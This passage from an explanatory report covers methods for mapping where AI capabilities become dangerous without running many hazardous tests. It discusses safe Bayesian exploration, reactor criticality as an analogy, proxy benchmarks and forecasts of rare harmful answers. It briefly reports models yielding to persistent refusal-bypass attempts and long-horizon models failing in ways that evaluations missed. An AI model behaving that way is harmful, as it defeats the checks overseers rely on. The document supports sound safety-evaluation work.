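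The lower threshold alone leaves a 16% chance of danger when there are few tests. If the evaluator uses only the confidence requirement and runs many tests, they can accept a predicted rate of 47%, and a small advantage for criminals then makes the condition almost certainly dangerous. Only using both keeps the chance of danger at 5% or less in all of these cases. Even both would not be enough if criminals were 20 points better, and the evaluator cannot use statistics to calculate how large the criminals' advantage is.

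Using both margins can take many more tests. In the earlier cyber example, the model succeeds 36% of the time with a command line and four hours. An evaluator who gets a typical result needs about 32 attempts to show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 50%, and about 390 to show that it is below 40%. With security tools and one hour, the true rate is 38%, and the same two results take about 44 and 1,600 attempts. None of these attempts is a crossing, so an evaluator with plenty of time and a small crossing budget might run them. Without them, the two conditions stay uncertified.

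Certifying several conditions together takes even more attempts. For nine unrelated conditions, a 95% guarantee for the whole group requires a guarantee of about 99.4% for each one, which takes roughly 2.4 times as many attempts per condition as a 95% guarantee for each condition separately.

### Cautious maps from incautious tests

None of this limits hazardous tests during the search. The nuclear evaluations were computer simulations, and simulating a store with a k-effective above 0.92 harms nobody, so Azzimonti and colleagues had no reason to avoid such evaluations and did not try to. With 12% of the space over that limit, an evenly spread starting set of 15 evaluations would include about two that exceed it.

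*H* counts only the safe conditions left out of the map, so the method doesn't consider the chance of a crossing when it chooses a test. Among the three candidates, it picked B, which happens to be less dangerous than C. But suppose two more conditions always have the same success rate as C. One good result at C could then certify three conditions at once, and the method would test C despite its 69% chance of being a crossing. A dangerous result can also improve a cautious map, because it helps locate the boundary, which reduces doubt about conditions just on the safe side.

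In the simulations with two variables, the conservative rules placed more tests inside the region to be certified than the rules that concentrate on the boundary did. If that region is the safe one, this means fewer crossings. But this effect was a by-product, and it largely disappeared with five variables.

Cautious testing does not guarantee a cautious map either, as the final doses chosen by escalation with overdose control showed. But the same model can support both kinds of caution. In *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* (2026), a robot maps a field with hazardous high-intensity areas. It uses the same confidence limits to outline those areas and to check each planned measurement location before going there.

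## Searching only where tests are probably safe

To avoid crossings during the search itself, an evaluator can judge each test by its worst plausible outcome before running it. The usual rule allows a test at condition *x* only if even the pessimistic prediction is below the threshold:

μ(*x*) + *c*σ(*x*) < *h*.

The number *c* is how many standard deviations the evaluator adds for caution. Researchers call a search under such a rule **safe exploration**. With *c* = 1.96 and a threshold of 0.5, it treats the three candidates from the earlier sections like this:

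| Candidate | Predicted success rate | Upper limit | Chance of danger | Test allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.398 | 0.003% | Yes |
| B | 0.45 | 0.646 | 31% | No |
| C | 0.60 | 0.992 | 69% | No |

The straddle rule chose C and the conservative method chose B. The safe rule leaves only A, which the evaluator already knows to be safe.

The search can move beyond A only if results at A also inform predictions for other conditions. Suppose a fourth condition, D, has a predicted rate of 0.35, an uncertainty of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.8 with A. Its upper limit is 0.546, so the rule forbids testing it. Twenty more attempts at A, if they go as predicted, lower that limit only to 0.533. Two hundred lower it to 0.494, and the evaluator may then test D. Safe exploration therefore avoids crossings by making many more attempts at conditions that were never in doubt.

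An appendix to *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses a stricter rule, which widens the interval to cover random error in the result as well as uncertainty about *f*. With 20 attempts per test, this raises A's upper limit to 0.519, which rules out even A. The stricter rule suits a medical trial, where each bad outcome is itself a harm. The simpler rule is enough for capability tests, because whether a test is a crossing depends on the true success rate.

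Zanette and colleagues tried their version on a height map of Maunga Whau, a volcano in Auckland, counting ground above 150 as safe. They started the search from one safe point and ran it ten times with 40 tests each. The tests spread outwards to heights of about 160 but rarely came near 150. Measurement error explains little of that gap, because its standard deviation was only about 0.4. The search stopped short mainly because the heights of untested ground were still uncertain. The researchers had also made the search easier by tuning the kernel on a few extra measurements from the same map. In a real search, those measurements would be tests too, and some might cross the limit.

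### SafeOpt step by step

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It is a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses a model such as a Gaussian process to find the best value of an unknown function in few tests. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulation, where a bad setting can break a machine or hurt a patient.

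SafeOpt needs a starting set of conditions known to be safe, because without one there is no way to choose a safe first test (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*). In robotics, this set often comes from a simulation or from experience, and it may contain only settings that perform poorly. For a capability evaluation, the natural choice is a short run with no tools.

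SafeOpt also needs a limit *L* on how much *f* can change per unit of distance between conditions. In its original setting high values are safe, because *f* measures how well a treatment or a robot works. A capability function is dangerous on the high side, so the inequalities point the other way. Each round then has five steps, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set them out:

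1. For every condition, calculate the interval μ(*x*) ± *c*σ(*x*) and keep only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals. Call its lower end *l*(*x*) and its upper end *u*(*x*).
2. Enlarge the safe set. A new condition *x*′ joins if some condition *x* already in the set satisfies *u*(*x*) + *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) < *h*, where *d* is the distance between the two.
3. Find the "expanders", which are safe conditions where a low enough result could let new conditions join. For these, *l*(*x*) + *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) < *h* for some *x*′ outside the set.
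4. Find the safe conditions that could still turn out to have the best value.
5. Among the conditions from steps 3 and 4, test the one with the widest interval. Then update the Gaussian process and start again.

An evaluator who wants a map rather than an optimum can drop step 4 without weakening the protection, because safety depends only on step 2. As long as the safe set contains nothing dangerous, the evaluator can choose tests within it by any rule, including straddle.

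If the assumptions hold, the entire search contains no crossing with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is much stronger than the overdose caps in drug trials, which limit the chance of a crossing separately for each test. SafeOpt also provably gets close to the best condition it can reach safely.

### What the search cannot reach

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, define the set of conditions a search can "reach safely" by repeating one step. Beginning with the starting set, each step adds every condition that the limit on change would prove safe if the search knew *f* at the conditions already in the set to within a small error ε. The process ends when a step adds nothing new. The search cannot reach conditions outside the final set, however many tests the evaluator runs.

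The earlier cyber example shows how much this can leave out. In the table of true success rates, quadrupling the time never adds more than 28 percentage points. Moving up one level of tools adds as much as 55, which is the difference at sixteen hours between no tools and a command line. Suppose the evaluator already knows both limits and starts with fifteen minutes and no tools, where the rate is 0%. The 28-point limit lets the evaluator test the other three no-tools conditions, one after another. But under the 55-point limit, adding a command line could raise the rate from 0% to 55%, so the search never reaches any condition with tools.

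A better starting set changes this completely. The table shows how many of the nine safe conditions the search certifies, first with exact results and then with an allowance for errors of up to ten points.

| Starting set | Exact results | Results up to 10 points off |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen minutes without tools | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Fifteen minutes with each set of tools | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Neither search makes any crossings. With the larger starting set and exact results, the search finds every safe condition. It cannot rule out danger in the other three, but it does not confirm that they are dangerous either.

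A dangerous stretch can also keep a safe search from reaching safe conditions beyond it. In the earlier series of 100 saved copies, a safe search starting at copy 1 would stop before the dangerous stretch at copies 40 to 45 and never certify the 34 safe copies beyond it.

Near the boundary, the problem is different, because errors in the results can stop the search early. With a command line, the model succeeds 36% of the time at four hours and 58% at sixteen. If the rate rises evenly with each doubling of the time, it passes the 50% boundary at about 9.7 hours. Suppose the search assumes that the rate rises by at most 28 points each time the hours quadruple. If results are exact, the four-hour result allows a test at eight hours, that result allows one at about 9.3 hours, and the search keeps getting closer to the boundary. But if results can be ten points off, the search has to stop where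 the true rate is about 40%, at a little over five hours. Tests between there and 9.7 hours would be safe, but the search can't establish that they are. Even getting this far requires about 200 attempts per condition, because a test of 20 attempts is often more than ten points off.

### A guarantee that rests on an unknown number

The multiplier *c* decides whether SafeOpt's guarantee holds. One of the standard formulas is

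*c* = *B* + *R*√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

*R* describes the size of the random errors, γ is the maximum information gain from the tests so far, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. *B* is an upper bound on the **norm** of *f*, a number that depends on the kernel and measures how large and uneven *f* is.

For example, suppose two neighbouring conditions have a correlation of 0.9, and values are measured from the starting prediction in units of the starting uncertainty. If *f* is 0.5 at both conditions, its norm is at least 0.51. If it is 0.5 at one and −0.5 at the other, its norm is at least 2.24, because such a sudden change is very unlikely under the kernel. Results at a few conditions can give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, since *f* may change abruptly between them.

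Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently calculate a trustworthy value of *B* in a realistic case. They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that an engineer could use to turn what they know into a number. The evaluator can't estimate *B* in a trial phase either, because every test in that phase would already have to be safe. As far as they could tell, everyone who had implemented SafeOpt avoided the problem by setting *c* to a convenient constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

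To measure the consequences, they generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10, and ran each version of the search 10,000 times per function, with 20 tests per run. The last column shows how far the search's final choice had climbed from the safety threshold (0%) to the true best value (100%).

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
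|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, *c* = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, *B* = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, *B* = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

An evaluator faces a single function, where the risk can be higher than the 4% average over 100 functions. On the worst function, more than a quarter of runs with *c* = 2 broke the limit. Setting *B* too low kept the average violation rate under the allowed 1%, but the rate on that function was 13 times as high.

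Choosing a very large *B* to be safe doesn't work, because it prevents too many runs from starting. Even with the correct value, three in ten runs never started, because the multiplier was above 10 and almost nothing passed the test in step 2. Doubling *B* raised that share to two in three. For comparison, candidate A passes the simple safe rule only while *c* is below 4.

The kernel can also be wrong. Even the version with the correct norm broke the limit in about 13% of runs when the kernel was set as if results carried over four times as far as they really did.

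### Assuming a limit on the slope

Their own remedy is to drop the norm and keep only the limit *L*. They call the method Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, or LoSBO, after the mathematical name for a function with a limited slope. Suppose a test at *x* gives the result *y*, and random error is never larger than *E*. A new condition *x*′ joins the safe set if

*y* + *E* + *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) < *h*.

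The proof is that the true value at *x* is at most *y* + *E*, and moving to *x*′ can add at most *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′). If the two limits are right and the starting set is safe, it is certain, not just probable, that no test will be a crossing. The Gaussian process still helps to choose the tests but doesn't determine which ones are allowed, so a bad kernel can waste tests without making them dangerous.

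On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to get started in only 0.02% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.9%, the best of all the versions. There is no proof that it explores well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would get stuck on some unusual functions, though they did not encounter any.

The researchers calculated *L* from the functions themselves and added a 10% margin. They gave SafeOpt the same value, so the comparison between the two was fair. But the results show only that someone who knows the steepest slope doesn't also need the norm, and leave open whether anyone knows that slope. A shorter paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), suggests taking it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leaves practitioners to judge whether the assumption fits each case.

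The main advantage of a limit on slope is that a security specialist can use examples to dispute a claim like "four times as long never adds more than 28 percentage points", which they can't do with "the norm is at most 10". The limit may still be wrong. For example, if one crucial tool makes performance jump, any limit strict enough to let the search move between sets of tools is false.

The limit on random error also fits success rates badly. Twenty attempts at a condition with a 50% success rate could, very rarely, all fail, so any *E* that the error never exceeds is too large to be useful. An evaluator would have to use an *E* that holds only with high probability, and the tests would again be only probably safe.

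Tokmak and colleagues relax SafeOpt's usual assumption about noise. Most versions assume errors of similar size everywhere, with few extreme ones. But in a test of 20 attempts, the standard deviation of the measured rate is about four percentage points when the true rate is 4% and eleven when it is 50%. Their method draws many simulated errors from a model of the noise, which may vary with the condition or have frequent extremes, and uses the largest one as the bound. To be 99% sure that every such bound fails at most 1% of the time, it needs about 500 simulated errors for the first test and 1,100 for the twentieth, which takes very little computation. The method still requires a safe starting set and a known norm. Fiedler and colleagues objected to assuming a known norm, but considered the usual noise assumption harmless in many cases.

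### Holding crossings to a target rate

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) assumes nothing about the shape of *f*, but in exchange it allows some crossings. Conformal prediction corrects a model's error bars by checking how often they have been wrong. The paper's method does this during the search, using a running score that rises after each crossing and falls a little after each safe test. The score sets the multiplier *c*. When the score is 0, *c* is 0, so the search may test anything that is more likely safe than not. When the score is 0.95, *c* is 1.96. When the score is 1 or above, *c* is infinite, and the search returns to the starting set until the score falls below 1.

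Suppose an evaluator plans 50 tests and accepts up to five crossings. With the step size from Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a crossing adds about 1.86 to the score and a safe test subtracts about 0.14. If the score starts at 0 and the first test is a crossing, the next seven tests must all come from the starting set. The guarantee needs no assumption about *f* because the search can always return to this set, where tests are safe. The search therefore cannot exceed five crossings, however wrong the Gaussian process is.

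Simulations compared the conformal method with SafeOpt, using a kernel that assumed results carried over three times too far. SafeOpt aims for no violations, but more than 30% of its tests broke the limit over a substantial part of the search. The conformal method had a target of 30% and stayed below it throughout. When the kernel and the norm were both right, SafeOpt made no violations in 20 tests and reached about 83% of the best possible value, while the conformal method, with up to 10% violations allowed, reached 84.5%. Allowing violations improved the result very little in that case, and is useful because it protects an evaluator whose model is wrong.

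Like the overdose caps, the guarantee covers only the tests, not the final map. It also requires the evaluator to recognise each test that crosses the threshold, which is hard when results are random. Zhang and colleagues handle this noise by counting every result near the threshold as a violation. With 25 tests of 20 attempts each and 90% confidence that the limit holds, any test with four or more successes would have to count as a violation. A condition with a true success rate of 36% is safe, but testing it would use up part of the violation budget about 96% of the time. More attempts per test would narrow the range of safe results that count as violations.

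### Spending a fixed number of failures

Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, assume that failures are often tolerable and very informative. They limit both the total number of tests and the number of failures. The limit on failures is what this report calls a crossing budget. Their method, XsF, needs no safe starting set. Until it finds a safe area, it favours tests that look both useful and likely to be safe, even though some will fail.

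After that, it keeps adjusting the chance of safety that a test must have. This requirement drifts down towards 1% while no failures occur, and faster if many failures and few tests remain. Each failure pushes it up towards 99%, by an amount that depends on how many are left. Ignoring the slow drift, a requirement of 10% would change as follows:

| Failures left after this one | New required chance of safety |
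|---|---|
| 9 | 19% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 1 | 99% |

While the required chance of safety is at or below 50%, XsF doesn't enforce it strictly. It multiplies each test's value by its chance of being safe and picks the test with the highest product, which lets it jump to safe areas that SafeOpt could never reach. Above 50%, XsF considers only tests that meet the requirement. Of the three candidates, a requirement of 99% would allow only A, and 65% would allow A and B. C has a 31% chance of being safe, so XsF could test it only while the requirement is at or below 50%.

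Marco and colleagues compared XsF with two methods that ignore the budget until it runs out and they have to stop. Each search could run up to 100 tests and have up to ten failures, and they repeated every comparison 50 times. "Shortfall" is the distance between the best safe value found and the true best.

| Method | Six variables: safe tests | Six variables: shortfall | Ten variables: safe tests | Ten variables: shortfall |
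|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement with constraints | 68 | 0.33 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Predictive entropy search with constraints | 61 | 0.14 | 16 | 0.74 |
| XsF | 90 | 0.09 | 28 | 0.70 |

With six variables, XsF lasted longer on the same budget and found better values on average, although results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation of its shortfall was 0.14). With ten variables, all three methods did badly. XsF also beat the other two at shrinking a neural network to under 15 kilobytes, with 20 tests and five failures, and at tuning a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 100 tests and 15 failures. However, these experiments were repeated only five and ten times, respectively.

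All of these tasks involved searching for a best value. To map a boundary instead, an evaluator would keep the budget rule but measure each test's usefulness with something like the straddle score. The budget does not guarantee a limit on failures. Once it is used up, XsF allows only tests that the Gaussian process gives at least a 99% chance of being safe. If 50 tests remain, each with exactly that chance and independent of the others, there is still a 39% chance of at least one more failure. If the Gaussian process is wrong, the chance could be much higher. An evaluator who cannot accept that risk has to stop testing when the budget runs out or return to conditions known to be safe, as the conformal method does.

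### Crossings or assumptions

The methods differ in what must be true for their limits on crossings to hold:

| Method | Crossings allowed | What the limit depends on | Safe start needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | None, with a chosen probability | Kernel, norm, slope and size of errors | Yes |
| LoSBO | None | Slope and largest error | Yes |
| Conformal | A chosen share of tests | Recognising each crossing | Yes |
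| XsF | A chosen number, without a guarantee | Gaussian process | No |

An evaluator who allows no crossings must assume something about untested conditions, and the estimated boundary depends on that assumption. In the earlier example of the model with a command line, suppose a safe search gives exact results of 4% at fifteen minutes, 15% at one hour and 36% at four hours. The evaluator wants to know how long the model can run before it might become dangerous.

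| Assumed limit per quadrupling of time | Earliest time at which the model could be dangerous |
|---|---|
| 21 points (the steepest rise so far) | 10.1 hours |
| 28 points | 8.0 hours |
| 56 points | 5.7 hours |

Every row uses the same results, but the answers differ by more than four hours. The first row is wrong, even though it comes straight from the data. The rate rises by 22 points over the next quadrupling, so the boundary is at 9.7 hours and a test at ten hours would cross it. Past results can show that an assumed limit is too low, but not that it is high enough.

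None of the rows gives a latest time for the boundary either, because that requires a test beyond it. A single set of attempts at sixteen hours would produce a rate of around 58%. If more time never lowers the rate, the boundary must then lie between four and sixteen hours, whatever the slope. These attempts would also check the assumed 28-point limit, under which the rate at sixteen hours cannot exceed 64%. A result of 90% would show that the limit is wrong, which no test up to four hours could have shown.

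This suggests that an evaluator with a small crossing budget should search safely first, then use the budget on conditions just outside the certified set. The crossings then happen when the evaluator knows most, and they are probably near the boundary. In the cyber example, ignoring random error, a safe search from the larger starting set tests all nine safe conditions. Testing two more conditions, sixteen hours with a command line and four hours with security tools, completes the boundary. At 20 attempts per condition, this takes 220 attempts and 40 crossings, compared with 240 attempts and 60 crossings for the whole table. The total number of attempts barely falls, but even someone who already knew the table would have needed those 40 crossings to establish the boundary by testing.

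If even those 40 are too many, the evaluator has to get the starting set and the slope limit from evidence that doesn't involve the dangerous task, such as the model's performance on harmless tasks.

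## Predicting danger from harmless tests

An evaluator can sometimes locate a danger boundary without crossing it by measuring something harmless that changes as the system nears that boundary. Nuclear engineers do this when they bring a reactor to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Their method is a useful standard for judging similar attempts in AI.

### Counting neutrons

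A weak source in the reactor emits a steady trickle of neutrons. On average, each neutron leads to *k* new ones in the next generation, where *k* is the k-effective of the plutonium example. While *k* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and one neutron from the source gives rise to a total of

*M* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

As *k* approaches 1, this multiplication *M* grows without limit, so no reading of *M* marks the critical point. But 1/*M* equals 1 − *k*, which falls to zero there. Operators rarely know the strength of the source, so they divide the initial count rate by the current one, and this ratio also reaches zero at the critical point.

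*Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a US Department of Energy handbook, gives readings from a reactor whose operator withdraws the control rods two inches at a time. The last column below shows where a straight line through the two latest readings reaches zero.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Inverse multiplication | Predicted critical point (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
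| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The solution in DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* puts the critical point at about 13 inches. The operator has a good estimate of it by four inches, nine inches before reaching it. The estimate at two inches, however, is much too high. An operator who trusted it and went straight to 14 inches would have passed the critical point, while one who moved at most half the predicted distance would have gone no farther than 12.

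Since 1/*M* = 1 − *k*, 1/*M* reaches zero at the boundary, but it may not fall in a straight line, because *k* may rise unevenly as the rods come out or as operators add material. According to the Los Alamos paper *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, the plot is usually a curve. One reason is that equal units of material can contribute unequally to the multiplication. Some curves lead to underestimates of the critical mass, which is the safe error, and others lead to overestimates.

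Operators cope by extrapolating again after every small step. *K-eff vs Fraction of Critical Mass* (Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues, 2014) describes a training exercise in which people stack uranium foils between plastic plates. Before adding the foil that should take the stack just past critical, they predict *k* from the last two points of the plot. In five repetitions, the prediction was within 0.003 of the measured value. A computer simulation was less accurate, putting the critical point about 1.5 foils too low because it lacked data on how the plastic scatters neutrons.

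The forecast's accuracy also depended on the choice of curve. Hutchinson and colleagues fitted one formula to simulated stacks of 6 to 22 foils, but it was so inaccurate near the critical point that they advised never using it. Measurements far from a boundary can make a forecast less accurate if they are given as much weight as those close to it.

### Proxies, ladders and smaller runs

A **proxy task** is a harmless task whose results evaluators use to predict performance on a dangerous one. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that tests for hazardous knowledge without asking a model to plan or build anything.

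No law connects a WMDP score to the danger threshold, so an AI evaluator has to guess which score corresponds to it, whereas a reactor operator knows before starting that the boundary is at zero. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, asks them to publish "hazardous capability indicators", their best estimates of how a model would score if it had reached a threshold.

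Under the template, a developer begins with cheap benchmarks and sets cut-offs well below the scores of human experts and leading models. For one test of laboratory protocols, the template lists scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, and leaves the cut-off blank for the developer to fill in. A model that reaches any cut-off must go through more intensive evaluations. A model with special training on chemical or biological data must go through them whatever its scores, because general benchmarks might not reveal what it had learned.

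Evaluators also look for harmless tasks that are prerequisites for the dangerous capability. If a model cannot do the prerequisite even after a serious effort to make it succeed, it very likely lacks the capability. This is a stronger argument than a correlation between scores, but passing does not show that the model has the capability, because it may still fail at another part of the dangerous task.

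A ladder can avoid many expensive tests, but a dangerous model that scores below the first cut-off never reaches them. Suppose the cheap test misses 5% of dangerous models and the expensive one misses 10% of those that reach it. The ladder then misses 14.5%, compared with 10% for the expensive test alone. Setting the first cut-off low makes sense because a false alarm there leads only to another round of testing.

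METR also asks developers to forecast how much training compute would take a model past each threshold, and to repeat the full evaluation whenever effective compute quadruples. This resembles adding foils one at a time. If a forecast puts the threshold at 64 times the current compute, the developer evaluates at 4 and 16 times and can correct the forecast each time.

When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied models' behaviour and checked its safeguards in smaller training runs and evaluations. It did this to gather more evidence of alignment rather than to find the compute level at which a dangerous capability appears. OpenAI's announcement did not include a figure for how well behaviour in a small run predicts behaviour in a large one.

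In September, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for such runs. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said that matching the rigour of nuclear power would be hard because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If new behaviour does emerge at each level, a small run is weak evidence of how a large one will behave. Safeguards such as the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI described in November can still help when a forecast is wrong.

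### Forecasting rare failures

A model may refuse a dangerous request in all of a thousand tests and still comply once in a million real conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from small samples. Here the number of queries changes, but the model stays the same.

They start from the idea that a single refusal doesn't show how often a model would answer harmfully. If the model received the same query many times, a small share of its answers would be harmful. They call this share the query's **elicitation probability**. This probability is continuous and can rise long before anyone sees a harmful answer, much as the neutron count rises before a reactor is critical.

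The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small sample.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters in deployment.

A straight line in these scores means that −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast shrinks it by a quarter again at each step:

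| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast chance that the riskiest query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | −2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, is the reason to expect a straight line. It shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution. This gives the method some theoretical support, though much less than the neutron law has.

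For the main tests, the researchers had another model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then calculated the probability that the tested model would give one particular harmful answer. This takes a single pass through the model and doesn't require it to write the answer, but the evaluator must already have that answer. Sampling real answers measures the danger more directly, but it takes far more computation, and each success produces hazardous text.

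The table gives their average errors as factors, so "50×" means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample.

| What they forecast | Using the ten highest scores | Using all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability of the riskiest query | 50× | 250× |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6–7× | 2,000–11,000× |
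| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20× | 320× |

As with the uranium foils, using the points nearest the danger gave better forecasts than fitting a curve to all the points. It also overestimated the danger more often, which is the safer error. For the riskiest query, it underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method of fitting all the points.

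An average error of 50× looks poor beside the paper's best-known result, that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes, some as small as 100 queries, the figure was 72%. If the 50× average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. An evaluator can't tell whether a forecast belongs to the useful majority or the useless minority without checking it against a larger sample.

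Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when that probability would exceed 50%.

These forecasts all assume that future queries resemble the sample. Criminals who learn from each refusal will break that assumption, and the paper did not test such attackers. It also extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand, but deployed models may answer billions of queries. The method also cannot predict how a new model will behave, because each model has its own elicitation probabilities.

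### Many harmless results and a few hazardous ones

An evaluator need not choose between proxies and the dangerous task. **Multi-fidelity estimation** combines many cheap, imperfect measurements with a few costly, accurate ones. A common model is

*f*(*x*) = *a* × *g*(*x*) + *d*(*x*),

where *g* is performance on the proxy, *a* is a scale factor and *d* is the gap that the proxy does not explain. Both *g* and *d* can be Gaussian processes. Harmless tests at every condition establish *g*, and a few attempts at the dangerous task establish *a* and show how the gap varies. If the gap is small and smooth, those few attempts are enough to correct the proxy everywhere.

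How much this helps depends on the correlation *r* between the proxy and the dangerous task. Even if the evaluator knows the proxy score perfectly, the uncertainty about *f* falls only to √(1 − *r*²) of what it was. The table starts from an uncertainty of 0.30, as in the earlier Gaussian process example, and shows how many attempts at the dangerous task would give the same reduction.

| Correlation | Uncertainty left | Equivalent attempts at the dangerous task |
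|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.28 | Less than 1 |
| 0.56 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 109 |

A harmless test that correlates only moderately with the dangerous one is almost useless, but its usefulness rises steeply once the correlation exceeds 0.9. The correlations in the lower rows of the table could make a real difference to a safe search. For example, if an untested condition has a predicted success rate of 30% with an uncertainty of 0.30, and the threshold is 50%, the safe rule forbids the test. If the proxy score then comes out as expected, the rule allows the test only when the correlation is at least 0.94. If the score is one standard deviation lower than expected, a correlation of 0.80 is enough, but 0.56 is not.

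Harmless results can therefore supply the larger starting set that a safe search needs, provided the evaluator knows that the proxy correlates strongly with the dangerous task. To estimate the correlation, the evaluator needs pairs of results, one from each task. If 12 pairs show a correlation of 0.95, the 95% interval is about 0.83 to 0.99, so the proxy could be as informative as 5 attempts at the dangerous task per condition or nearly 80. The evaluator can collect most of these pairs at safe conditions, where attempting the dangerous task is not a crossing, and then use the few hazardous tests to check whether the relationship still holds past the boundary.

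The pairs of scores also have to come from the kind of change the proxy is meant to predict. Scores on almost any two tests rise together over several years of model releases, so even a very high correlation across releases does not show that the proxy can predict what happens when one model gets better tools or more time.

### When the proxy misleads

A proxy can saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. The reference scores in METR's template show this starting to happen with models from 2024. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o scored 85.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3% and o1 91.8%. On SimpleQA, a harder test of facts, the same models scored 39.0%, 28.9% and 42.6%. The gaps are wider on SimpleQA, and GPT-4o scores higher than Claude instead of lower. The neutron count, by contrast, changes fastest just before the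 critical point.

Saturation does little harm in a ladder of tests. A model that scores near the top of a benchmark is above the cut-off, so it goes on to the next test, and the developer only loses a way to clear models without further testing. Saturation does more harm when someone extrapolates from the flat scores and concludes that progress has stopped. Replacing the benchmark with a harder one usually solves this for a while.

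A proxy may also be weak because it tests only one of the steps involved in misuse. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three steps of chemical and biological misuse on 12 commercial models: what a model knows, how well it resists persistent attempts to bypass its refusals, and how usable its answers are once it complies. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. By the table above, knowing one measure perfectly would be about as informative as one direct test of another. With only 12 models, these correlations are rough estimates, and a measured 0.557 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.86.

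Leaving that step untested does not always mean missing a danger. If misuse requires both knowledge and a usable answer, the chance of getting both can't be higher than the chance of getting either one alone. In that case, a low knowledge score rules out that path, and a high one may be a false alarm. The virus protocol study and the laboratory trial described earlier fit this pattern, because help with the written plan did not extend to the practical work.

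Harmless tests miss dangers when a model can reach a harmful result without the tested step. A model that knows little biology might look up what it needs, or succeed through persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for very long tasks failed in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Those were failures of behaviour more than of measured ability, but a capability test designed for short runs also misses what a model can do only in long ones.

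OpenAI then paused access, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and found that models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in use. A proxy can therefore become more accurate, though in this case only after the failures had occurred.

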